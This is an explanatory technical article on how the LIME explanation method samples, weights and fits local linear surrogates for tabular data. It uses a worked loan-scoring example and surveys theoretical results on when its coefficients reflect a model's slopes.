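# When LIME's Gaussian Sampling and Local Linear Fit Do Not Suit the Model Being Explained

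## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It generates many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original input. The explanation is the linear model's coefficients, which measure how strongly each feature of the input pushes the prediction up or down. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and the free Python package lime implements it for text, images and tables.

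LIME is designed for the common case where people can query a model but cannot understand it by inspection. A random forest averages the results of hundreds of decision trees, and a neural network passes its inputs through many layers of learned numbers. Even someone who can see all of those numbers cannot tell from them why the model refused a particular loan. Sometimes the user cannot see them at all, because the model runs on another company's server. LIME works in both cases because it only needs a function that takes an input and returns a number. That function is the model being explained, written f below. The input whose prediction needs explaining is the instance, written ξ.

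Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME's aim with a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation is a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can compare the list with her medical knowledge and decide whether to rely on the prediction.

To be useful, such a list must be short enough to read and must match how the model behaves near this patient. The second requirement, called local fidelity, is weaker than having to describe the whole model. A feature that matters a lot across all patients may be irrelevant for this one, and vice versa.

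### The objective

LIME turns the two requirements into one minimisation. Among a class of simple models, it looks for the model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The term L measures how badly g reproduces f near the instance, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The winning g is the surrogate. In the 2016 paper g is linear and L is a weighted squared error:

L = Σᵢ πᵢ ( f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ) )²

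Here the xᵢ are the perturbed inputs that LIME generates and sends to f. Each zᵢ is the same point in a simplified form that a person can follow, such as a row with a one for each word that is present and a zero for each word that is absent. The weight πᵢ falls as the point gets further from the instance. The paper sets it to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ is a width that the user chooses.

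The paper sets the complexity Ω to infinity for a surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients and to zero for any other. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate them. They run the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, until K features remain, then fit those features by least squares. Explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 perturbed points, took under three seconds on a laptop.

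The paper acknowledges that there may be no faithful linear explanation if f is strongly non-linear even close to the instance. It suggests estimating how well the linear model fits the perturbed points and showing that estimate to the user. The package returns such an estimate.

"Why Should I Trust You?" reports experiments with LIME on product reviews, newsgroup posts and photographs, but none on tables of numerical measurements. One experiment used logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words for any review, so the words each model relied on were known. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME can pick out the right features, but it doesn't show whether the sizes of the coefficients are right. Another experiment used a classifier deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the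 background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing explanations and 3 did afterwards.

LIME perturbs text and images differently. For text, it deletes randomly chosen words from the document. For images, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and fills a random selection of them with a flat colour. In both cases it either keeps or removes each word or patch, and does not sample from a normal distribution. Only the weighting is Gaussian, with the weight of each altered copy following a bell curve in its distance from the original.

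### What the package does with a table

Features in a table have no obvious "off" value. Most models can't produce a sensible output if the income is deleted from a loan application, so the tabular part of the LIME package replaces it with a number drawn from a normal distribution.

An invented example will show each step. A lender's model scores applicants in points, with more points for safer applicants, using yearly income and existing debt (both in thousands of dollars). The applicant in question earns 70 and owes 4. The package starts from the training data and computes a few statistics for each column:

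| Feature | Training mean | Standard deviation | Quartiles | This applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 20 | 36, 48, 62 | 70 |
| Debt | 10 | 6 | 6, 9, 13 | 4 |

To keep the arithmetic checkable by hand, suppose the hidden model is very simple:

score = 50 + 0.5 × (income − 50) − (debt − 10)

The formula gives this applicant 50 + 10 + 6 = 66 points. LIME has no access to the formula. It can only submit pairs of income and debt values and collect the scores.

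LIME's reference documentation gives 5,000 as the default number of perturbed points. In the code, one of these is the instance itself and the other 4,999 are random. The package sends all of them to f. For a classifier, it collects the probability of each class and fits a separate surrogate for every class the user asks about. For a model that predicts a quantity, like the lender's, it collects the predicted number.

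Next comes the distance D from each perturbed point to the instance, by default the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The package converts it into a weight:

weight = exp(−D² / 2ν²)

The kernel width ν sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Its default is 0.75 × √d, where d is the number of columns. The loan table has two columns, so ν is about 1.06 and 2ν² is 2.25. The formula in the 2016 paper has no factor of 2, so the same width gives different weights in the paper and the package. A width of σ = 1 in the paper corresponds to ν ≈ 0.71 in the package.

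The package then fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with an added charge for large coefficients. It chooses an intercept b₀ and coefficients bⱼ to minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ ( f(xᵢ) − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼzᵢⱼ )² + λ Σⱼ bⱼ²

with λ = 1 and no charge on the intercept. This replaces the plain least squares of the 2016 paper.

By default an explanation lists at most ten features. If the user asks for six or fewer, the package builds the list one feature at a time, always adding the feature that improves the fit most. If the user asks for more than six, it fits all features together and keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and instance value. The loan table has only two columns, so the explanation includes both.

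The output is a list of coefficients, sorted from the largest in absolute value to the smallest. With it comes the surrogate score, which is the weighted R² of the fit:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ πᵢ ( f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ) )² / Σᵢ πᵢ ( f(xᵢ) − f̄ )²

where f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. A score of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every output exactly, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than predicting the average every time. The package computes R² on the same perturbed points that it used for the fit.

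The package generates the perturbed points and represents zᵢ in one of two ways, depending on the setting `discretize_continuous`.

### Binned mode

The setting is on by default and makes LIME split every numerical feature at its quartiles into four bins, each with about a quarter of the training rows. The applicant's income of 70 falls in the bin "income > 62", and the debt of 4 falls in the bin "debt ≤ 6".

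To create a perturbed point, LIME first draws a bin for each feature, with probabilities equal to the shares of training rows in the bins. It draws the income bin independently of the debt bin. The model takes numbers as input, so LIME then draws a value inside each chosen bin from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training values in that bin, cut off at the bin's edges. The outermost bins end at the smallest and largest training values. For example, a perturbed point might fall in the income bin from 36 to 48 and the top debt bin, with an income of 43.1 and a debt of 15.8. The lender's model gives it a score of 40.75 points.

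LIME replaces the point's values, 43.1 and 15.8, with ones and zeros before passing them to the surrogate. Each feature becomes 1 if the point shares the applicant's bin and 0 if it does not, so this point becomes (0, 0) and the applicant is (1, 1). LIME also computes the distance from these ones and zeros, so D² is the number of features on which the bins differ. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a mathematical analysis of the package's default behaviour for tables, writes the resulting weight as exp(−‖1 − z‖²/2ν²), where 1 is the instance's row of ones.

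With two features there are only four kinds of perturbed point. Suppose that the values LIME draws in the four income bins average 27, 41, 55 and 77, and that those in the four debt bins average 4, 7.5, 11 and 17.5. The 4,999 random points then divide up roughly like this:

| Income > 62 | Debt ≤ 6 | Number of points | Distance | Weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 312 | 0 | 1.00 | 69.5 |
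| 1 | 0 | 937 | 1 | 0.64 | 61.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 937 | 1 | 0.64 | 51.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2,812 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 43.5 |

The averages follow a regular pattern. Sharing the applicant's income bin adds 18 points whatever the debt, and sharing the debt bin adds 8 points whatever the income. Weighted least squares therefore returns an intercept of 43.5 with coefficients of 18 and 8. The ridge penalty lowers the coefficients to about 17.97 and 7.99. The change is tiny because the weights in the table add up to almost 2,700, against a penalty of 1. The user sees something like this:

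- income > 62.00: +18
- debt ≤ 6.00: +8

The top line means that this model scores incomes drawn from the applicant's bin about 18 points higher, on average, than incomes drawn from the other three bins. It does not measure the effect of another thousand dollars of income. An applicant who earns 63 would get the same line as one who earns 90, apart from random variation between runs.

The surrogate's terms add up to 43.5 + 18 + 8 = 69.5 points for this applicant, while the model's output is 66. They differ because the surrogate's total is for the average point in the applicant's bins, which has an income of 77, and this applicant earns 70. The package returns the surrogate's value for the instance along with the coefficients, so a user can make the same comparison. The surrogate score would be roughly 0.6 here, because the lender's model output varies with income and debt within each bin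 and across the three bins that LIME groups together as 0, and a surrogate built on ones and zeros cannot represent that variation.

LIME handles categorical columns the same way, but without the quartiles. If the lender also recorded whether applicants rent or own their homes, LIME would draw "rent" or "own" at the rates found in the training data and give the surrogate a 1 whenever the draw matched the applicant's actual status.

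### Unbinned mode

With `discretize_continuous` set to False, LIME keeps numerical features continuous and draws each one separately from a normal distribution with that feature's training mean and standard deviation. For the loan table, it draws incomes from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and debts from one with mean 10 and standard deviation 6.

These distributions are centred on the training data, whatever the applicant's own values. Every applicant's perturbed points therefore come from the same distributions, and only the weights differ. Descriptions of LIME as sampling "around" the instance can be misleading for this reason. LIME's documentation lists an option, `sample_around_instance`, that centres each normal distribution on the instance, but it is False by default and has no effect when binning is on. Another option replaces plain random draws with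 Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws more evenly over each feature's range.

Before computing distances, LIME standardises every feature by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. A difference of 20 in income then counts as much as a difference of 6 in debt. The applicant becomes (1, −1), one standard deviation above the mean on income and one below it on debt. The first row below is the applicant and the other three are possible perturbed points:

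| Income | Debt | Standardised | Distance | Weight | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4 | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 66 |
| 66 | 7 | (0.8, −0.5) | 0.54 | 0.88 | 61 |
| 50 | 10 | (0, 0) | 1.41 | 0.41 | 50 |
| 30 | 16 | (−1, 1) | 2.83 | 0.03 | 34 |

An applicant with average income and average debt still gets 41% as much weight as the instance being explained, while the poorer and more indebted applicant in the last row gets almost no weight.

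The surrogate takes the standardised values as its inputs, so each coefficient gives the change in score when a feature increases by one standard deviation. For the lender's model, the fit returns about +10 for income (0.5 points per thousand dollars, times 20) and about −6 for debt (−1 point per thousand dollars, times 6). The surrogate score is almost 1 because the invented model is a straight-line formula. Dividing each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation converts it back to points per thousand dollars.

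In unbinned mode, debt has a negative coefficient, although binned mode gave it +8 for the same applicant and model. Both are correct. The +8 is for the condition "debt ≤ 6", which this applicant meets and which raises the score. Without binning, the coefficient is for the amount of debt, and more debt lowers the score. A reader who sees only a coloured bar labelled "debt" needs to know which mode produced it to interpret the colour.

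Without binning, the package reports each feature's coefficient rather than its contribution to this applicant's score. The user can calculate the contribution by multiplying the coefficient by the applicant's standardised value, which gives 10 × 1 = 10 points for income and −6 × −1 = 6 points for debt. Together, these account for the 16-point difference between this applicant's score (66) and an average applicant's (50).

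When a table has more than ten columns, LIME chooses which ten features to list by the size of each feature's coefficient multiplied by the instance's value. In binned mode that value is always 1, so only the size of the coefficient matters. In unbinned mode the value is the instance's standardised distance from the training mean. A feature on which the applicant is exactly average therefore has a product of zero and goes to the bottom of the ranking, even if the model is more sensitive to that feature than to any other.

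## The separate assumptions behind the word Gaussian

A statement that LIME makes a Gaussian assumption can mean several things. Gaussian is another word for normal. It may refer to the distributions that LIME draws its perturbed points from, to the bell-shaped curve that it uses for the weights, or to the random errors of textbook regression. People often mix in two further ideas: that the features vary independently, and that the model is roughly linear near the instance. These five assumptions enter at different places and support different things:

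| Assumption | Where it enters | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed points come from normal distributions | Generating the points | Where the points land; the exact formulas in some theorems |
| Each feature varies independently of the others | Generating the points | Whether the combinations are realistic; reading one coefficient separately from the rest |
| Closeness follows a Gaussian-shaped kernel | Weighting the points | The size and shape of the effective neighbourhood |
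| The model is close to linear in the effective neighbourhood | Nowhere in the calculation | Reading the coefficients as the model's slopes |
| Errors around the surrogate are Gaussian noise | Nowhere in the calculation | Exact confidence intervals and significance tests |

The effective neighbourhood is the distribution of the perturbed points after weighting, which is the region that the surrogate describes.

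LIME's sampling and weighting are choices in the procedure, so they are the same for every model. The assumptions that the model is close to linear and that its departures from the surrogate look like noise may be false for a given model.

### Sampling and weighting

The Python package uses normal draws, but the 2016 paper doesn't prescribe them, and other versions of LIME don't use them by default. Gruber's *LIME and Sampling* describes the R version, which by default draws uniformly within each bin. It also offers a normal distribution or a kernel density estimate, which is a smoothed histogram of the feature. A normal distribution puts very few points far from the mean, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* suggests that a distribution with heavier tails might suit financial data better, because extreme values are more common there.

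Normal draws also make the mathematics easier. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved a theorem about LIME's coefficients that assumes normally distributed perturbed points and a linear model. The normal distribution let them compute the necessary integrals exactly. They remark that matching the distribution of the data is not so important. Their later analysis, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, allows data with any distribution and mainly requires the model's output to be bounded.

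Independence is a separate assumption from normality, because features with any distribution, including a normal one, can be either independent or correlated. LIME draws each feature separately, so the perturbed points don't preserve correlations in the training data. If the lender's high earners usually carry large debts, LIME will still generate many high earners with almost no debt.

The unrealistic combinations do have one benefit. With straight-line distance, the Gaussian kernel splits into one factor per feature:

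exp(−(D₁² + D₂²) / 2ν²) = exp(−D₁² / 2ν²) × exp(−D₂² / 2ν²)

Features that LIME draws independently therefore remain independent after weighting, apart from chance, so in unbinned mode the coefficient for income stays the same whether or not the surrogate also includes debt. This is rarely true of regression on real data. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assumption Lean Regression* that when features are correlated, adding or removing one can change another's coefficient and even reverse its sign.

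The kernel is Gaussian only in shape. Its weights are not probabilities, and using it assumes nothing about how the data are distributed. In the copy of its code on Hugging Face, the package accepts any other function that turns a distance into a weight. Changing the function or width changes the effective neighbourhood, so the surrogate describes a different region of the model.

### Linearity and noise

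Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to make no assumptions about the model, so linearity matters only when someone interprets the result. To read the lender's unbinned coefficient of +10 as "another 20 thousand of income adds 10 points", the user must assume that the score rises in a nearly straight line across the effective neighbourhood.

Garreau and von Luxburg describe linearity as a local assumption, so the model doesn't have to be linear everywhere. They expect that a limit on the model's curvature near the instance could replace this assumption. The width of the region also matters, because a curve that is almost straight over a short range can bend noticeably over a longer one.

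Textbook regression adds the assumption that the data scatter around the line as Gaussian noise. LIME's data are different, because most trained models return the same output for the same input every time. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) splits the distance between an observation and a fitted line into noise, which is random variation in the response, and nonlinearity, which is the distance between the true average response and the line. For such models, the noise is zero in unbinned mode, so all of the surrogate's error is nonlinearity.

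Buja and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two random sets of five points from a noise-free curve. Least squares gives a different line for each set, but it gives the same line for both when the points come from a straight line. Unbinned LIME behaves the same way. Its coefficients vary between runs because the model is nonlinear, though the ridge penalty also contributes a tiny amount of variation.

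Binned mode has something like noise, because the model's scores vary among points that share the same ones and zeros. The distribution of these scores depends on the model and the bins, and there is no reason for it to be normal.

Least squares returns the same coefficients whether or not the errors are assumed to be Gaussian. The assumption matters for exact tests and confidence intervals, which the LIME package doesn't report.

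### Why LIME does not need normal data

Gruber describes the option to draw from normal distributions and asks whether the features really are normally distributed. LIME can work even if they are not, for two reasons.

LIME fits the surrogate to its own perturbed points, not to the training rows. In unbinned mode, two training sets with the same means and standard deviations give the same explanation of the same model, apart from random variation, even if one is bell-shaped and the other has two separate peaks.

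Least squares wouldn't need normal data or normal errors even if the rows were included. Berk and colleagues explain that a unique best-fitting line exists as long as the variables have finite variances and no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. The errors don't have to be equally spread, and the true relationship doesn't have to be linear.

Where the points land matters, and so does how the model behaves there. Buja and colleagues proved that the best-fitting slopes depend on the distribution of the points if and only if the true response is nonlinear. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a misspecified model by this dependence.

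Berk and colleagues give an example in which women and men in some industry have different levels of education, but the same curve relates education to income for both. Straight lines fitted to the two groups will have different slopes. An analyst might conclude that education affects income differently for women and men, although the groups differ only in where they sit on the curve. The same can happen with LIME, where the effective neighbourhood takes the place of the group. Two applicants in different parts of a curved model can get different coefficients, and so can one applicant at two kernel widths.

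*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) reaches a similar result for explanation methods in general. If no simple surrogate of the chosen kind can match the model being explained, any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in some other. One explanation can be right for many neighbourhoods when the model belongs to the surrogate's class, such as when both are linear.

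### Four thought experiments

Each of the following cases uses unbinned mode and the same applicant as before. Only the coefficient for income matters here.

When incomes are normally distributed and the lender uses the original linear formula, LIME returns the same +10 points per standard deviation as before, or 0.5 points per thousand. Halving the kernel width shifts the effective neighbourhood towards the applicant, but the coefficient stays at about +10 because the slope is the same everywhere.

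**Exponential data, linear model.** Now suppose that incomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 50, so most applicants earn little and a few earn a great deal. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so LIME draws incomes from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50. These samples match the data poorly, and about 16% of them are negative.

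The lender's formula still returns a score for a negative income, and that score lies on the same straight line as the others. LIME reports +25 per standard deviation, and dividing by 50 again gives exactly the right value, 0.5 points per thousand.

The recovery depends on the model being linear wherever the sampled points land. If the lender's software gave every negative income the same fixed score, the coefficient would change. The recovery also depends on running LIME in unbinned mode. Han and colleagues note that a surrogate with binary inputs is not a true approximation of a model with continuous inputs, so a binned surrogate cannot exactly represent a linear model. For a linear model, the binned coefficient depends on the average values drawn in each bin, and skewed data change those averages.

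Incomes are again normally distributed, but the model is now a step function that gives 40 points to anyone earning less than 50 and 60 points to everyone else. The applicant earns 70, so a small change in income does not change the score, and the slope there is zero.

LIME returns about +9 per standard deviation. After weighting, the incomes have a mean of about 59 and a standard deviation of about 15, which leaves roughly a quarter of the weight on incomes below the step. The model scores those incomes lower, which tilts the fitted line upward. Halving the default kernel width lowers the coefficient to about +4. The data are perfectly normal, so the shape of their distribution can't be the cause of the slope.

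**The incomes form two clusters.** Half of the applicants earn about 30, the other half earn about 70, and nobody earns between 40 and 60. The mean is 50 and the standard deviation is about 20, so LIME draws nearly the same incomes as it did for the normal data. About 43% of the weight falls in the empty range between the clusters.

Suppose the model gives 40 points to everyone below the gap and 60 points to everyone above it. The training data include no incomes inside the gap, so the score there could be almost anything. LIME's coefficient for income is about +24 if that score is 0 and about −8 if it is 100. The two models give every real applicant the same score, but income raises the score in one explanation and lowers it in the other.

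Both explanations are calculated correctly. Each coefficient is the slope of the best-fitting line through the model's outputs, including its outputs for people who don't exist. The error is in reading that slope as a description of how the lender treats its applicants.

How often this happens in practice depends on how trained models behave where data are scarce. Gruber warns that unrealistic points close to the instance could make an explanation untrustworthy even when the local fit looks good. He didn't encounter the problem in his own work, which he attributes to his models being well behaved in sparse regions. Binned mode would mostly avoid this gap, because it draws values near the averages of the training rows in each bin. But it draws each feature's bin independently, so it can still land in gaps that only appear when two features are combined.

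The table sets out the four results for unbinned mode. The two remaining combinations follow from the same reasoning.

| Training data | Linear model | Model with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Recovers the slope | About +9 where the true slope is zero; changes with the kernel width |
| Exponential | Recovers the slope, even with some impossible incomes | Depends on where the points land, including at impossible incomes |
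| Two clusters | Recovers the slope, as long as the model is also linear in the gap | Depends on the model's scores in the gap; the sign can reverse |

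## What LIME returns when the assumptions hold

When the sampling and the kernel are both Gaussian, LIME's coefficients have exact formulas. In unbinned mode, each coefficient is the model's average slope over the effective neighbourhood. In binned mode, it is the difference between two averages of the model's output. The formulas hold in the limit of many perturbed points, without the small ridge penalty. They show that binned mode has problems even when the model is linear.

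### Where the weighted points lie

For one feature in unbinned mode, let μ and σ be the training mean and standard deviation, ξ the instance's value and x a drawn value. The sampling density of x times its kernel weight is, up to a constant,

exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(x − ξ)² / 2ν²)

The exponents add up to a single quadratic in x, so the product is another bell curve. Comparing the terms in x² and in x gives its centre and variance:

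μ̃ = (ν²μ + σ²ξ) / (ν² + σ²)

σ̃² = ν²σ² / (ν² + σ²)

The centre μ̃ lies between the training mean and the instance. A narrow kernel moves it towards the instance and shrinks the variance towards zero, while a very wide kernel leaves the original sampling distribution almost unchanged.

In the loan table's standardised units, μ is 0, σ is 1, ν² is 1.125 and the applicant sits at (1, −1). The centre is therefore 1/2.125 ≈ 0.47 on income and −0.47 on debt, with a standard deviation of about 0.73 on each. In thousands of dollars:

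| Feature | Training data | This applicant | Effective neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | mean 50, s.d. 20 | 70 | mean 59.4, s.d. 14.6 |
| Debt | mean 10, s.d. 6 | 4 | mean 7.2, s.d. 4.4 |

The surrogate describes people who earn around 59 and owe around 7. The centre of this group is slightly less than halfway from the average applicant to the one LIME is explaining, and with more features the default kernel width moves it even closer to the average. The perturbed points include the instance itself, with a weight of 1, but it hardly affects the fit because the other 4,999 weights add up to about 1,650.

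### Unbinned coefficients are average slopes

The features stay independent after weighting, so the least-squares coefficient for feature j is its covariance with the model's output divided by its variance:

bⱼ = E[(xⱼ − μ̃ⱼ) f(x)] / σ̃²

Here E is the average over the effective neighbourhood. Stein's lemma, a property of the normal distribution, turns this expression into an average slope. The density φ of xⱼ has the derivative

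φ′(xⱼ) = −(xⱼ − μ̃ⱼ) φ(xⱼ) / σ̃²

The average in the numerator is an integral that contains (xⱼ − μ̃ⱼ) φ(xⱼ), which equals −σ̃² φ′(xⱼ). Integration by parts moves the derivative from φ to f. The boundary terms vanish as long as f doesn't grow extremely fast, because the density falls to zero so quickly. What remains is

E[(xⱼ − μ̃ⱼ) f(x)] = σ̃² E[∂f/∂xⱼ]

and dividing by σ̃² gives

bⱼ = E[∂f/∂xⱼ]

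The derivation requires normally distributed samples, which LIME always draws in unbinned mode, and a model with a reasonably well-behaved slope. The model doesn't have to be linear. The lender's formula has constant slopes, so the average slopes equal the slopes at the instance, which are the +10 and −6 points that LIME returned earlier.

When the formula is curved, the slope LIME returns can differ from the slope at the point being explained. Suppose the score were income²/100, with income in thousands of dollars. At an income of 70, another thousand dollars adds about 1.4 points. LIME returns the average slope over the effective neighbourhood, which is 59.4/50 ≈ 1.19 points per thousand. For a quadratic, the average slope is always the slope at the centre of the neighbourhood, so the whole 15% shortfall comes from the centre being at 59.4 instead of 70.

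The same result appears in optimisation, where people estimate a gradient by regressing a function's outputs on random inputs. *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation* (2023) points out that this regression estimates the average gradient, not the gradient at a point. It also notes that the estimate is generally biased for a finite number of points unless the function is linear, but that the bias disappears as the number grows. LIME's surrogate is a weighted version of that regression, so averaging many runs with few samples each isn't quite the same as doing one run with very many samples.

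Some models have no useful slope to average, such as the earlier step function, which jumps from 40 to 60 points at an income of 50. Stein's lemma still applies, but to a smoothed version of the model, whose value at each point is the model's average over a normal distribution centred there. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased for the smoothed function but biased for the original. The smoothed step's slope is the size of the jump times the density of the effective neighbourhood at 50, or 20 × 0.022 ≈ 0.44 points per thousand. This is about +9 per standard deviation, the coefficient LIME returned for this model earlier. Smoothing often helps an optimiser converge, but it may not suit someone who wants to know what happens to an applicant with an income of 70.

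### The link to smoothed gradients

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) connected LIME to SmoothGrad, which explains a model by averaging its gradients at random points near the input. SmoothGrad averages them because the gradient can change sharply over tiny distances. Unlike LIME, SmoothGrad needs access to the model's gradients.

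Their version of LIME, called C-LIME, keeps features continuous, draws points from a normal distribution around the instance, gives all points equal weight and fits ordinary least squares. They proved that in expectation C-LIME and SmoothGrad return the same explanation:

Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where a is a random point from the normal distribution and Σ is that distribution's covariance matrix.

The package draws its points around the training mean and then weights them, so its explanations differ from C-LIME's, but the same algebra holds for a normal distribution with any centre. Unbinned LIME therefore returns the SmoothGrad explanation at μ̃ rather than at ξ, the point the user asked about. For the loan applicant, this explains someone who earns 59.4 and owes 7.2. Turning on `sample_around_instance` gives the sampling distribution and the kernel the same centre, so μ̃ equals ξ. The result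 is still an average over a region, with the same standard deviation of 0.73 per feature.

The theorem holds for any invertible covariance matrix, so each coefficient would still be an average slope if LIME drew correlated normal features and kept all of them in the surrogate. With independent features, the coefficient also stays the same when LIME drops other features.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that C-LIME gives similar explanations for nearby inputs when it uses many points. Their bound gets looser for models with steeper gradients and for smaller sampling variances. But in their experiments, which included online shopping and finance data, smaller variances led to faster convergence and to robust explanations with fewer points. C-LIME and SmoothGrad both needed far fewer points than the theory required, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

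### Binned coefficients compare two averages

Replacing the features with ones and zeros breaks the direct link to slopes. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the formula that takes its place, for the package's default weights and any bounded model. With p bins per feature and d features, the coefficient for feature j approaches

βⱼ = c⁻ᵈ [ p²c²/(pc − 1) × E(π zⱼ f(x)) − pc/(pc − 1) × E(π f(x)) ]

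where c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) exp(−1/2ν²)

Here E is the unweighted average over the perturbed points, π is a point's weight, and zⱼ is 1 if the point shares the instance's bin on feature j. The constant c is the average factor that one feature contributes to the weight, so cᵈ is the average weight of a point.

The formula is easier to read after some rearranging. Dividing each expectation by the corresponding average weight turns it into a weighted average of the model's output, and the coefficient becomes

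βⱼ = (average output over points that share the bin) − (average output over points that do not)

For the lender's model, perturbed points with an income above 62 have a weighted average score of about 64.2, and the others average about 46.2. The difference is the +18 that LIME reported.

With a very wide kernel all the weights approach 1, and the formula turns into

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) × ( E[f(x) | same bin on feature j] − E[f(x)] )

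LIME compares the model's mean in the instance's bin with its overall mean. Because the overall mean includes that bin, the difference is smaller than the difference between the bin and the rest. The factor p/(p − 1), which is 4/3 for quartiles, corrects for this. In the loan example, points in the applicant's income bin average 63.5 before weighting and all points average 50, so the coefficient is 4/3 × 13.5 = 18 again.

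The theorem doesn't cover an instance outside the range of the training data, such as an applicant who earns more than anyone in the table. It also leaves out the ridge penalty and feature selection, but neither omission matters much at the default settings. In the paper's tests on linear models with 10 and 20 features, using 5,000 points and the default penalty, the average coefficients matched the formula closely.

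### Sums of models and unused features

Each coefficient is the difference between two averages, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the explanation of f + g is the explanation of f plus the explanation of g. A random forest's explanation is therefore the average of its trees' explanations. Small changes to a model also change its explanation only slightly. If two versions of the lender's model never differ by more than one point, each average differs by at most one point and each coefficient by at most two.

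The other property is that LIME gives a coefficient of zero to a feature the model ignores. Suppose the lender's table also included the applicant's shoe size, and the model never used it. Shoe size stays independent of income and debt after weighting, so the points that share the applicant's shoe-size bin have the same weighted mix of incomes and debts as the points that don't. The two groups therefore have the same average score, and the coefficient for shoe size is zero.

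*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that for every bounded model, however nonlinear, LIME gives unused features a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. It also tests this on wine data with a kernel ridge regressor, a smooth nonlinear model, that could not use the last six features. LIME's coefficients for those six were zero to within sampling noise. In unbinned mode the result follows directly, because an unused feature has a slope of zero everywhere.

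One benefit of LIME's unrealistic sampling is that features the model doesn't use get zero weight. If shoe size and income were correlated in the training data, a surrogate fitted to real applicants could give shoe size some of the credit for a curved effect of income, even though the model ignores it. But LIME can also give a coefficient of zero to a feature that the model uses.

### Why equal slopes get unequal coefficients

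For a linear model with slope aⱼ on feature j, the general formula simplifies to

βⱼ = aⱼ × (average value drawn in the instance's bin − mean of the other bins' averages)

This is proportional to the slope, so doubling the model's slope doubles the coefficient. The multiplier depends on the instance's bin. Here are the income coefficients for four applicants to the same lender, whose model always adds 0.5 points per thousand:

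| Income bin | Average drawn in this bin | Mean of the other three averages | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 36 | 27 | 57.7 | −15.3 |
| 36 to 48 | 41 | 53.0 | −6.0 |
| 48 to 62 | 55 | 48.3 | +3.3 |
| above 62 | 77 | 41.0 | +18.0 |

Two applicants who earn 61.9 and 62.1 get income coefficients of 3.3 and 18, though the model treats them almost identically. An applicant who earns 55 and owes 4 would see debt (+8) listed above income (+3.3), while our applicant, who has the same debt, sees income listed first.

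These numbers make more sense as contributions than as slopes. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* points out that Kernel SHAP, a related method that divides a prediction among the features, gives each feature of a linear model its slope times the difference between the instance's value and the feature's mean. For an income of 70, that is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. LIME's +18 is a coarser version of the same idea, using the applicant's whole bin in place of the exact income and the other bins in place of the mean. A small coefficient is therefore reasonable for a nearly average income, but a user would be wrong to conclude from it that the model barely uses income.

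### How a feature the model uses can vanish

The earlier theorem by Garreau and von Luxburg covers a slightly different version of binned mode. The model is linear, the perturbed points are normal with the same variance σ² for every feature, and the bin edges are exact quantiles of that distribution. The weights depend on the actual distance between a point and the instance, and not on the number of bins that differ. They proved that the coefficients then concentrate around

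βⱼ = −aⱼ θⱼ / (αⱼ (1 − αⱼ))

The quantity αⱼ is the share of the effective neighbourhood that falls in the instance's bin on feature j. The quantity θⱼ is σ̃² times the difference between the neighbourhood's density at the upper edge of the bin and its density at the lower edge. The effective neighbourhood is the normal distribution with centre μ̃ and variance σ̃² from before. (The paper's main text prints the variance formula as σ̃, but its lemmas treat the expression as σ̃².)

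This is again a slope times a difference of averages. The weighted points average μ̃ⱼ − θⱼ/αⱼ inside the bin and μ̃ⱼ + θⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) outside it, so the inside average minus the outside average is −θⱼ/(αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)).

Garreau and von Luxburg tested the theorem on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features, 10,000 perturbed points and a kernel width of 1. LIME correctly gave the eight unused features coefficients of about zero. The other two features have slopes of equal size, but the theorem gives them coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1, and the results of the 20 runs matched. The researchers concluded that users shouldn't read too much into the size of a coefficient. When they reduced the width to 0.53, only the second coefficient disappeared.

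The formula for θⱼ explains the disappearance. It is zero when the density is equally high at both edges of the bin, and for a bell curve this happens when the centre μ̃ⱼ lies exactly at the bin's midpoint m. Points inside and outside the bin then have the same average, so a linear model gives them the same average output. Setting μ̃ⱼ equal to m and solving for the width gives

ν² = σ² (ξⱼ − m) / (m − μⱼ)

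A positive solution exists only if the midpoint lies between the training mean and the instance.

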